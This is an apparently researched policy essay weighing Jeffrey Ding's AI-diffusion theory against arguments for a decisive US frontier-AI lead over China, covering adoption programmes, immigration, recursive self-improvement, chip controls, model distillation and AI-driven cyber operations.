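In February 2023, Ding told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that its latest annual report used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. That September, he told the Senate intelligence committee that its report on protecting American innovation did not mention diffusion or adoption. He urged both bodies to stay calm about China, revive Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, and fund colleges and advisers that can help small businesses use AI. He also warned the commission that even popular interventions can backfire and that doing nothing is sometimes defensible.

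In a 2023 essay excerpted by ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider and Matthew Mittelsteadt drew on Ding's forthcoming book and praised America's record of adapting its education to new technologies. They also thought buyers could navigate the AI market more easily if developers disclosed their training data and intended uses.

By 2025 people who worked on national security were making similar arguments, though officials still spoke of a single race. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* recalls that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, justified selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates by the need "to win the AI race". Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND reply in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that there are at least five races. They give the United States a narrow lead in the race to artificial general intelligence and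 a much weaker position in the others. To get AI into factories, logistics and energy, they propose tax credits and grants, along with retraining and better unemployment benefits for workers who lose their jobs. They share Ding's interest in adoption, but he opposes chip controls and they would enforce strict ones.

*Rethinking the Global AI Race*, a July 2025 commentary in Just Security from the think tank CNAS, used Ding's image of a marathon and called for changes to education, workforce training and public institutions.

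Two days later the White House published its AI Action Plan. In it, the White House said slow adoption was holding AI back more than any lack of models or tools, which is close to what Ding had been saying for two years. But the White House was most concerned about large, established organisations, and singled out health care, while Ding worries more about small businesses. The actions the plan recommends to federal agencies include regulatory sandboxes (which let companies test products under relaxed rules), common standards, lighter regulation and export promotion. The plan provides no funding of its own.

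A year later, Culbreth (2026) observed in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* that American discussion of diffusion still centred on chip controls and on getting allies to adopt American systems, and asked for more attention to Americans' own use of AI.

### Ding's verdict and the administration's case

Ding gives the Action Plan some credit for recognising the bottleneck. But in the interview excerpted in *China vs. USA*, he compared the plan to "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out". He thinks the administration's other policies have hurt America's ability to spread AI over the next few decades much more than the plan has helped it. Examples include the limits on foreign students and the cuts to education that he mentioned to UBS, both of which reduce the supply of engineers.

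The administration starts with the supply of AI because it believes businesses will adopt AI when it is good, cheap and legal. It therefore wants the government to speed up the building of data centres and power plants and remove rules. Officials also argue that fifty different sets of state laws would burden start-ups most. When Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, testified on the plan, the subcommittee's chairman said it was critical for Congress to pass a federal framework, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Even CSIS, which wants a much bolder adoption policy, gives the administration "enormous credit" for easing shortages of chips, energy and infrastructure.

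The two sides are partly discussing effects that fall in different decades. A new data centre can lower the price of AI within two or three years, while a student who decides in 2026 not to come to Ohio leaves Ohio firms with one fewer engineer in the 2030s. Ding has not quantified either effect, so his claim that the harm is much larger is a judgement. Whether it is right depends on how long businesses will need engineers to adapt AI to their work.

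### Would firms adopt AI anyway?

Firms already have strong reasons to adopt a technology that saves them money, and American businesses' use of AI grew during 2026 without much federal help. If the government pays for something a firm would have bought next year anyway, taxpayers lose money and adoption hardly changes.

CSIS replies that markets have often spread much simpler inventions too slowly, and gives three reasons. Some of the benefits of adopting a technology go to firms other than the adopter, for example when competitors copy what worked. Firms often don't know what they need, and can't judge advice before paying for it. Firms also differ, so using AI well, especially in industry, often takes a custom mix of software, machinery and reorganisation that nobody can sell as a finished product.

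The government also gains from adoption. Atkinson (2026), in *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power*, calculates that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would make the American economy 22 percent larger by 2045 and cut annual deficits by $640 billion. The 22 percent is simply one point a year compounded over twenty years, and would be the same whatever caused the growth. The deficit figure does show why firms deciding on their own may invest too little, since they ignore the extra tax revenue that everyone else will share.

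The best test of whether such help changes what firms do is a lottery the Dutch government held in 2004 for vouchers worth up to €7,500, which small firms could spend on research by public institutes. Maarten Cornet and colleagues (2006) compared the winners with the losers and found that, out of every ten vouchers, eight paid for projects that would not otherwise have gone ahead, one paid for a project the firm would have bought anyway, and one went unused. So the objection was mostly wrong about these firms. But small firms rarely buy outside research, while many already buy chatbot subscriptions, so a voucher for a subscription would probably waste more money than one for an engineer's time.

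Low adoption can also be sensible. Rinehart (2026) testified to the Senate that farmers in the Wheat Belt adopted tractors in the 1920s, while those in the Corn Belt took another two decades. He quotes the economist Daniel Gross, who explains that manufacturers first designed tractors for narrow uses and only later made them general enough for other farms. A government adviser in 1922 might have done best to tell an Iowa corn grower to wait. If AI agents are still unreliable at a firm's particular work, better agents will help the firm more than a grant will.

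### Advisers for small manufacturers

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which the Commerce Department runs through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest thing the United States has to an adoption service. Its advisers visit small and medium-sized manufacturers, look for problems in how they work, and help them choose equipment and train staff. Bennet (2026), in *NIST Opens Funding Competition for 14 New Manufacturing Extension Partnership Centers*, counts nearly 1,400 advisers at more than 450 locations. The programme has a federal budget of $175 million for 2026, and states, client fees and other sources cover the rest.

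Funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership has been in doubt since April 2025, when NIST told lawmakers it would not pay nearly $12.9 million due to some of the programme's centres. According to Today's Medical Developments' *2026 begins, uncertainty continues* (2026), the administration gave way after members of both parties objected, but soon began withholding money again. The president's 2027 budget would end the programme, partly on the stated ground that it promotes diversity, equity and inclusion. IndustryWeek's *Trump's New Budget Eliminates MEPs; Eight States Without Contracts* quotes the head of the centres' trade association, who could not work out what this referred to and listed AI among the centres' services. Iowa, where Ding grew up and his test of American adoption, was among the states still waiting for a contract.

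*Defend American Manufacturing Act* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's office's summary of a bill to protect the programme, claims that nearly 90 percent of centres have frozen hiring or laid off staff. Semafor's *Senators want to restore manufacturing program cut by Trump* reports that six centres in Ohio closed after officials froze more than $6 million. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the bill in July. It would force the department to release the money, according to *Sens. Schiff, Husted, Kim, Moreno to Unveil Bipartisan Legislation* (2026), also from Schiff's office.

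Less than two weeks later, NIST invited bids to run 14 new centres in 13 states and Puerto Rico, "with a renewed focus on advanced technology adoption". Manufacturing Dive puts the total at $46.5 million and lists AI and robotics among the technologies. The awards range from $706,300 for Alaska to $15.6 million for California, according to Hujber (2026). Ohio's share is about $6.1 million, close to the sum that officials had frozen there, so some of this money probably replaces old services instead of adding to them. In September, Putre reported that a manufacturers' association would take over Ohio's programme from the state (*Ohio Manufacturing Extension Partnership Funding Restored*, 2026). An audit the month before had found errors in how Ohio ran it, though Putre also asked whether officials had singled the state out unfairly (*Ohio Manufacturing Extension Partnership Audit Highlights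 Errors*, 2026).

The administration therefore wants to end a programme that it is also rebuilding around new technology. The first Trump administration made a respectable case for ending it, arguing that the centres should live on fees and other non-federal income. If their advice is as valuable as they say, manufacturers should be willing to pay for it. But a small manufacturer that has never used such advice can't know what it is worth.

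The programme measures its effect by asking clients how many sales and jobs they owe to it and adding up the answers. This is a weak method because clients can only guess what would have happened without help. Ron Jarmin (1999), a Census Bureau economist, instead compared plants that had used manufacturing extension services with plants that had not. From 1987 to 1992, labour productivity grew between 3.4 and 16 percent more in the client plants. That is an extra 0.7 to 3 percent a year, which is a lot for a few days of advice. Firms that ask for help may be better run to begin with, and Jarmin tried to correct for this, but help was not assigned at random.

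Clifford Lipscomb and colleagues (2018) followed later clients and also found higher productivity in most groups from 2002 to 2007. Plants with fewer than twenty employees gained under every statistical model the researchers used. This matters for AI because the smallest firms are furthest behind in adopting it.

These findings allow a rough estimate of the programme's value for money. Schiff's office says that 65,000 firms would lose services if the programme closed. If it serves all of them in a year and other funders match the federal money, it spends about $5,400 per firm. Suppose that AI gives a firm with $3 million of value added a gain of about $100,000 a year, the bottom of Jarmin's range, and that advice leads some clients to adopt it two years early. The programme would then cover its costs if about one client in 38 did so. That share is small, but the estimate assumes that advice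 about AI in 2026 is as good as advice about machine tools was in 1990. There is also only one adviser for every 46 of these firms, and nobody knows how many of the advisers can set up an AI system.

### Colleges and applied technology centres

Ding told the Senate that supporting community colleges might matter as much as producing the best AI experts. These colleges offer mostly two-year degrees and short courses, often to people who already have jobs. The hope is that a dental practice or a parts supplier will adopt AI once someone on staff knows how to use it.

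Issues in Science and Technology's *Community Colleges Are Training the Applied AI Workforce* describes an assignment at Miami Dade College. A student has a language model draft a reply to a customer, tests the reply against a checklist for accuracy and privacy, and records what the model got wrong. The assignment teaches the kind of ordinary skill that matters in Ding's theory, though it is far from frontier research.

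CSET warned in 2022 that policymakers were focusing on four-year degrees and underusing community colleges. The colleges have since made progress on AI education largely on their own. Jyotishi, who studies the future of work at the think tank New America, complained in July 2025 that the Action Plan understated the work of more than 1,100 colleges already teaching AI. *The Role of Community Colleges in Expanding Capacity in Undergraduate AI Education* (Computing Research Association, 2026) argues that, with the right investment, every community college could offer a qualification in applied AI.

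Since July 2026, students from poorer families have been able to use Pell grants, the main federal grants for students, on job courses as short as eight weeks. At least 70 percent of a course's students must complete it, and 70 percent must find work. These requirements protect students from useless courses, but they may discourage colleges from trying AI courses when nobody yet knows which employers want the skill.

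Job training can raise earnings. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that prepare low-paid workers for particular industries, and found that participants went on to earn over a tenth more than applicants turned away at random. But those programmes screened applicants carefully and supported participants closely, which an ordinary evening class does not. Higher wages also don't necessarily mean more adoption, because a graduate can earn more by moving from a firm that doesn't use AI to one that already does.

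CSIS tries to address this by tying the courses to local firms. It proposes "AI Adoption Accelerators", in which colleges would ask nearby businesses what stops them from using AI, train students to solve those problems, and send the students in as interns or employees. The government would reward participating colleges by paying more of the overhead costs on their federal research. This could be a powerful incentive, since overheads come to more than 40 percent of direct research funding by one estimate. A university with $100 million of federal research would gain $1 million a year from each extra percentage point. But the incentive wouldn't reach community colleges with no federal research, which are often the closest to the firms that need help.

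It may be better to start by training advisers. NSF's *AI Ready America Workshop Report* lists networks that already reach nearly every part of the country, including farm extension offices, small business centres and libraries. The workshop's participants thought money for AI skills would be best spent on the staff of these networks, ahead of the public they serve, because each staff member advises many people. These staff lack the training, time and funds to add AI to their work.

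Applied technology centres take on technical problems that are too hard for a small firm and too ordinary for a university. Ding cites Philip Shapira and Jan Youtie on such institutions. The best-known example is Germany's Fraunhofer Society, which earns much of its income from contracts with companies. Diego Comin and colleagues (2019) matched its contracts with data on German firms and found that sales and productivity grew faster in firms that worked with it more. However, firms with good prospects may commission more research, which could explain part of the difference.

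The United States has no equivalent on that scale. NIST is starting a small pilot version, in which existing manufacturing centres will develop and test shared ways of using new production technology, beginning with two topics. If one centre works out how to inspect castings with a camera and a small model, a hundred foundries could copy the method, which could be much cheaper than sending an engineer to each foundry to solve the same problem.

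### Government as a customer, and shared standards

Governments can also spread a technology by using it themselves. A public hospital or tax office gives suppliers a first customer, trains staff who later move to private firms, and shows others what works. The Action Plan tells federal agencies to adopt AI quickly, and in August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, arranged for agencies to use ChatGPT for a year at $1 each. At that price, the main expense is the time officials spend learning to use the software and checking its work. The price may also rise sharply once agencies depend on ChatGPT.

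The most relevant evidence is Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel's (2014) study of Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard. Private developers in those cities then used the standard more than developers in similar cities did, and more local architects and builders qualified in it. The effect also spread to neighbouring cities. Private developers could follow because the cities had helped create a supply of people who knew how to do the work. Federal purchases of a chatbot do less to create such a supply, since most of the know-how stays with an AI company in California. A contract with a local firm to automate a county's building permits would do more to build local expertise.

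Standards can make adoption less risky because a firm can know that its new software will work with its old machines. They can also help buyers tell good products from bad ones. The Action Plan therefore calls for NIST to bring together industries such as health care, energy and agriculture to agree on standards. Writing them costs little, but changing everything that doesn't comply can be expensive.

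Over two days in 1886, railways in the American South converted 13,000 miles of track to a gauge compatible with the rest of the country's. Gross (2020) found that traffic then shifted from steamships to the railways, but total shipments did not grow. The railways had formed a cartel and kept their prices up. By analogy, common standards for AI agents would help small firms much less if a few suppliers controlled the market.

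### Skilled immigrants

Immigration is probably the quickest way to get more engineers, because another country has already paid to train them. It costs the government almost nothing, but policy is becoming more restrictive. Congress caps new H-1B visas, the main kind for skilled workers, at 85,000 a year for most employers. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 charge, initially for one year, on new applications for workers abroad. Google can pay that for a star researcher, but a company in Dubuque that wants someone to connect a model to its inventory records almost certainly can't, so the charge is hardest on the employers Ding cares about.

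When companies apply for more visas than are available, the government allocates them by lottery, which gives researchers a natural experiment, but their results conflict. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen (2022) compared lottery winners and losers from 2006 and 2007 and found that an extra visa had little effect on a firm's patents and that the visa holder largely displaced other workers. Parag Mahajan and colleagues (2024) used census data on the 2007 lottery and found that winning firms grew and were more likely to survive, without employing fewer American-born graduates. These gains were larger in small firms. Neither team measured whether firms adopted new technology, though growth in small firms is closer than patenting to what Ding expects.

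### An office to assess technology

From 1972 to 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment studied new technologies for Congress. Ding wants to bring it back because he thinks Congress lacks balanced assessments of where China and the United States stand. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it, so a single line in a spending bill could restart it. The office cost a little over $20 million a year when it closed, roughly twice that in today's money. In 2019 the House proposed $6 million to revive it, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

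This is the cheapest of Ding's proposals and the least directly connected to the businesses that would adopt AI. Nobody could measure its effect on adoption, because it would work only by changing what members of Congress believe and how they vote. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already has a team, set up in 2019, that does similar work. A new office might still be useful if it pressed for better data. The US government cannot tell whether China is adopting AI faster, and Congress could spend a great deal on the wrong remedy before it found out. A regular survey of small firms would help more than another general report on the AI race.

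### Does public distrust slow adoption?

In its Action Plan, the White House named distrust of AI as one cause of slow adoption. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 32 percent of Americans said they trusted AI, compared with 72 percent of people in China. Distrust plausibly slows adoption in hospitals and schools, where patients and parents can object. Workers who expect AI to replace them also have little reason to show their employer how it could do their jobs, and voters can elect people who will restrict it.

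Yet distrust has not stopped individuals from trying AI. Tens of millions of Americans started using chatbots between 2021 and 2025, even as the share who told the Pew Research Center they felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 to 50 percent. Distrust may matter more for the deeper changes that Ding thinks produce the gains, because these need more than one person's consent. A hospital that reorganises its wards around AI, for example, needs its nurses to agree.

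People who agree that distrust is a problem disagree about how to address it. Many in the administration think that heavy regulation feeds fear and delays useful products. Schneider and Mittelsteadt wanted disclosure rules so that buyers could trust what they bought, and Ding told the Senate that "sensible guardrails" would not let China race ahead. Kahl and Mitre's proposals for retraining and unemployment benefits may also make people more willing to accept AI, by making it less disastrous to lose a job to it. No study seems to have tested which approach would lead more firms to adopt AI.

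Congress may soon have to choose between slowing AI development and speeding up adoption. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes a possible majority for each. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could unite to slow development and curb the big technology companies, or more pragmatic members of both parties could unite to speed up adoption. The think tank plainly prefers the second. But the two groups might agree on more than it suggests, because a populist who distrusts OpenAI can still vote to send advisers to machine shops in Ohio. Bernie Moreno, who represents that state, is one of the Republicans behind the bill to protect the manufacturing programme.

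## Could a lead in frontier AI be decisive?

A lead in frontier AI could be decisive if the leading country advanced faster than rivals could copy it, or used its lead to do something rivals could not later undo. There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much less evidence that this is widening the United States' lead over China. A lead of a few months matters most in cyber operations, which Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory largely does not cover.

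People who expect AI to break the pattern of steam and electricity have four main arguments. AI helps build better AI, so a small lead may grow. AI agents can do much of the engineering that adoption requires, so adoption may take years instead of decades. Hackers and armed forces can use a better model almost immediately. And developers can keep their best models from rivals. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, calls those who expect an early and lasting advantage "sprinters". He includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and part of the American national security community. The company leaders stand to gain if governments believe them, but Webster warns against dismissing the argument for that reason alone.

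Anthropic makes all four arguments in some form, though its position is closer to Ding's than one might expect. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and lists domestic adoption as one of four areas of competition. It also accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Anthropic still ranks model quality first because it expects better models to cause the biggest geopolitical changes and to drive much of the adoption.

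### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group treats it as a spectrum, from AI writing some of developers' code, as it has for years, to models building their successors without human help. Rhodium thinks full automation is not yet possible but may be near.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means AI's help alone raised the old pace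 by about 70 percent.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

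METR also measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that this length rose for software tasks from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with the length doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

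Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added in May 2026 and, according to a later securities filing, more than 90 percent in September. The company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the spring of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

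Eight times as much code has only doubled the rate of progress because extra code is not always useful, and code is only part of the work. Suppose that programming and testing take up 80 percent of a project and that AI makes them ten times as fast. The project goes only about 3.6 times as fast, because people still do the remaining fifth at their old pace. Even if AI did the programming and testing instantly, the project would go only five times as fast.

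That fifth consists largely of choosing what to work on and deciding which results to trust. Anthropic gave groups of agents an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results, whereas two human researchers had closed about 23 percent in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. If people keep making these choices, that will limit how fast AI can improve itself.

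Some researchers think the companies exaggerate. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech complains of a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa sees steady progress but no game changer. METR's findings partly answer these doubts, since outsiders also found that AI was speeding up the work. But the findings don't address national advantage, because METR compared Anthropic mainly with its own past and not with Chinese laboratories.

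### When would a small lead grow?

Faster research does not by itself increase the number of months by which a follower trails. Suppose a Chinese laboratory takes the same path as an American one, six months later, and speeds up at the same points. It will always be six months behind, but the difference in ability will grow, because the leader makes more progress in six months when research is faster.

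The lag grows only if the follower advances more slowly than the leader did at the same stage. Anthropic argues that China would, because it has fewer chips. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and when AI does the research, it can also run more AI researchers. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, roughly estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

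If the Chinese laboratory starts six months behind and takes 1.9 times as long as the American one on every step, it will be almost 17 months behind after another year. That is within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure by 2028. But if the follower can match any model within six months of its release by copying it, its lag cannot grow much beyond six months, however slow its own research is.

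The lag has not grown in this way so far. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put Chinese companies about six months behind in January 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. In April, Chan (2026) put the lag at several months or more in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The Asia Society's estimate for the year was two to three months, and the late-November warning of a nine-month lag was partly a forecast. The estimates measure different things, so they do not form a trend, but none of them puts the frontier out of China's reach.

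*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic itself saw Chinese rivals rapidly closing the gap through distillation. This is some evidence against the idea that a lead grows on its own. Anthropic claims the lead would grow if Washington stopped the copying and the leakage of chips.

Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson, doubt even that in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). They argue that recursive self-improvement gives a durable lead only if progress becomes exponential, whereas most technologies have diminishing returns. The disagreement is about whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Suppose the first model takes a year to build and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each model also takes twice as much work as the one before, the next two take 16 and about 21 months, so progress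 slows despite the speedup. If each takes only 1.25 times as much work, the next two take 10 and about 8 months, and progress keeps accelerating until something else stops it. METR's findings look more like the second case, but one year is a short time to judge from.

Arbel and Tokson expect hardware and electricity to stop it. China is strong in electricity; Chan reports that it added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. But China already has more room for AI chips than chips to fill it, so the extra electricity will help less than it might seem until China can make or buy more chips.

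### Slowing down while keeping the controls

In September 2026, Amodei called on developers to slow down, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His reasons concern safety, but he also wants to keep China from catching up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Rhodium explains that if recursive self-improvement is powerful enough to need limits on its pace, the United States can accept them only if China slows down as well, and chip controls are a way to slow China without its consent.

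Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait would shorten the American lead by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. But their tools would be up to three months older than necessary, and this would matter more as each model became better at research than the last.

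Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without losing its real advantage, which is in chips rather than a few months of research. He puts the chip lead at about nine to one. If China has one unit of computing power and uses half of it for research, the United States could match that half and still have 8.5 of its nine units left for running AI, 17 times as much as China. This argument for chip controls depends little on leading at the frontier. The advantage he describes comes from running many more AI workers across the economy and the armed forces, which is close to what Ding means by adoption.

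Parrack also warns that the lead is illusory if China can steal models or the secrets behind them. The controls protect the United States, but they also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, so Anthropic's case for them needs support from people who do not sell frontier models.

### Can agents do the work of adoption?

Ding's theory starts with ordinary engineers, because somebody has to fit a new technology to each business. If an AI agent can do this work, the technology comes with the engineering skill needed to adopt it, which was not true of the dynamo. Adoption would then depend less on schools and training and more on good agents and enough chips to run them. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raised this possibility in their review of Ding's book. Anthropic believes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, because each employee will direct many agents.

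When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days. But Anthropic has well-organised computer systems and engineers who can tell whether an answer is right, and a parts supplier in Iowa may have neither.

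Better AI models have not quickly led to equally widespread use by ordinary businesses. While the length of tasks that AI can complete grew roughly tenfold in a year, the share of American businesses using AI rose by only about seven percentage points. Few executives in an international survey reported any effect on productivity. These figures partly reflect the weaker models of 2024 and 2025, since agents that can do a day's work are less than a year old.

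Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted something like this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations as separate processes. Adoption depends on how fast organisations, laws and habits change, so they expect it to take decades even if AI methods improve quickly.

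They also think that test results overstate how useful AI is in practice. One of their examples is a widely used American tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but when researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of cases. After an experience like that, a hospital will reasonably test the next tool slowly, even if it is a good one.

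How much agents could shorten the process depends on which parts of the work they can speed up. Suppose a business needs ten years to reorganise around AI, with four spent on technical work and six on retraining, contracts, regulation and deciding who does what. Agents that did all the technical work instantly would cut the total to six years. To cut it to two, they would also have to speed up the non-technical work, for example by drafting contracts and training staff.

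New companies are a better reason to expect fast adoption. A start-up that designs its work around agents has no old processes to replace, and it can take customers from companies that change slowly. This could happen within a few years in software or accounting. It is much less likely in hospitals, schools and government offices, which rarely close when a better one opens.

Even if agents spread AI quickly, the country with the best model would not necessarily gain the most. Chinese companies could use Chinese agents in the same way, and agents six months behind may be good enough for most office work. Fast adoption would shorten the long diffusion process Ding describes in both countries. It would favour the United States only if its agents were much better or if China lacked the chips to run enough agents of its own.

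### Cyber operations and war

The case for being first is strongest in cyber operations, where using a better model doesn't require new factories or a retrained workforce. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. In its first weeks, it found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important systems, and in one month it helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

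American officials seem to agree about the danger. In *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, Seth (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the brief June limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models were meant to protect infrastructure. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations.

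The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose a new model finds 10,000 software flaws and a rival gets a similar model six months later. If software makers have fixed 90 percent of the flaws by then, the rival can still exploit 1,000; if they have fixed only half, it can exploit 5,000. Anthropic says that fixing flaws, rather than finding them, is now the bottleneck for defenders. Ordinary software maintenance is therefore part of national power, and it is the kind of dull, widespread competence that Ding thinks people undervalue.

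It is harder to show that a short lead would decide a war. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new model's military abilities "in weeks, not years". That may be true of a software update for drones that an army already has and knows how to use, but buying the drones, connecting them and learning to use them takes years. In their study of electricity, Ding and Allan Dafoe found that general-purpose technologies changed warfare broadly but late. Their evidence has little bearing on software that armed forces can copy and install overnight, so it is a better guide to drone factories than to hacking.

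In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances matter too. Arbel and Tokson add that hackers could not easily disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to networks. They think a country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering, disabling or threatening to destroy its rival, and that any such attempt would be a catastrophe. A temporary lead could still be very valuable, for example if it let one country plant hidden access in the other's power grid.

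Since Ding leaves military power largely outside his theory, he can be right about economic growth even if Anthropic is right about cyber operations.

### Can developers keep their best models from rivals?

Ding expects the basic advances behind a general-purpose technology to spread, but a developer can keep a particular model for internal use or refuse to sell access to it. Chhabra (2025), representing Anthropic, told the Senate that the company had barred customers in China and majority-Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview further, limiting access to approved partners.

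Customers can easily evade bans. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers had more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could pass for normal use. Chan considers distillation a serious problem but thinks it explains only part of China's progress, because Chinese laboratories also publish innovations of their own. If so, stopping distillation would slow them, but they would keep trying to catch up.

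Competitors may work out a secret method without copying the model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering, and said little about its training. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson think o1's release itself helped, because it showed competitors the approach worked. By that reasoning, a developer that wanted to keep its lead would have to hide what its model could do as well as how it worked.

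Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments can restrict powerful models to a few actors, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. According to an older comparison in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

Some technologies do stay secret or hard to copy for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. Both need expensive factories and practical knowledge that engineers cannot get from a published paper. China cannot buy the lithography machines, which makes advanced AI chips much harder for it to produce. If factories are harder to copy than ideas, Washington has more reason to control chips than to rely on keeping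 models secret. Arbel and Tokson see chip design, lithography and power as the most likely sources of a lasting lead.

Restricting a model to approved partners also keeps most American businesses from benefiting from it, while selling it widely makes it easier for rivals to distil. The more the United States relies on secrecy to stay ahead, the less its best models can contribute to the economic gains that Ding's theory attributes to widespread adoption.

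### What would count against each side?

People who expect a lead in frontier AI to be decisive and people who expect slow diffusion can both explain almost any single year's results. The first group can say that the acceleration has only begun, and the second can say that the gains take decades. More specific predictions would make it easier to tell who is wrong.

| Question | Against a decisive lead | Against slow diffusion or easy copying |
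|---|---|---|
| Does a small lead grow? | AI does most research in American laboratories, but Chinese models stay less than a year behind | The lag passes a year and keeps growing, even after Chinese laboratories adopt the same methods |
| Do agents do the work of adoption? | Agents can complete month-long tasks, but most small businesses work as before | Small businesses without engineers reorganise around agents within two or three years, and their productivity jumps |
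| Does being first matter in war? | Rivals get similar abilities within months and have lost nothing lasting | A country uses a short lead to gain something its rival cannot reverse |
| Can developers withhold models? | Rivals match unreleased models within months | Rivals fail to match them for a year or more |

Mythos Preview is a practical test of the last question. The time from April 2026 until a Chinese model matches it at finding software flaws is better evidence than any general estimate of the gap. Less than six months would support Arbel and Tokson's view, and more than a year would support Anthropic's.

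The lag in months is also a better measure than the difference in test scores. Suppose an American model improves from 80 to 98 percent on a test while a Chinese one improves from 71 to 96 percent. The gap shrinks from nine points to two, but the Chinese model goes from making about one and a half times as many mistakes as the American one to making twice as many. That matters if a company wants to run an agent unsupervised overnight.

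Chip controls complicate the first test, because a lag that grows while Washington is tightening them could be caused by recursive self-improvement, the shortage of chips, or both. If the leading American laboratory also pulls steadily away from American competitors that have plenty of chips, recursive self-improvement is probably contributing to its lead.

### Policies for an uncertain future

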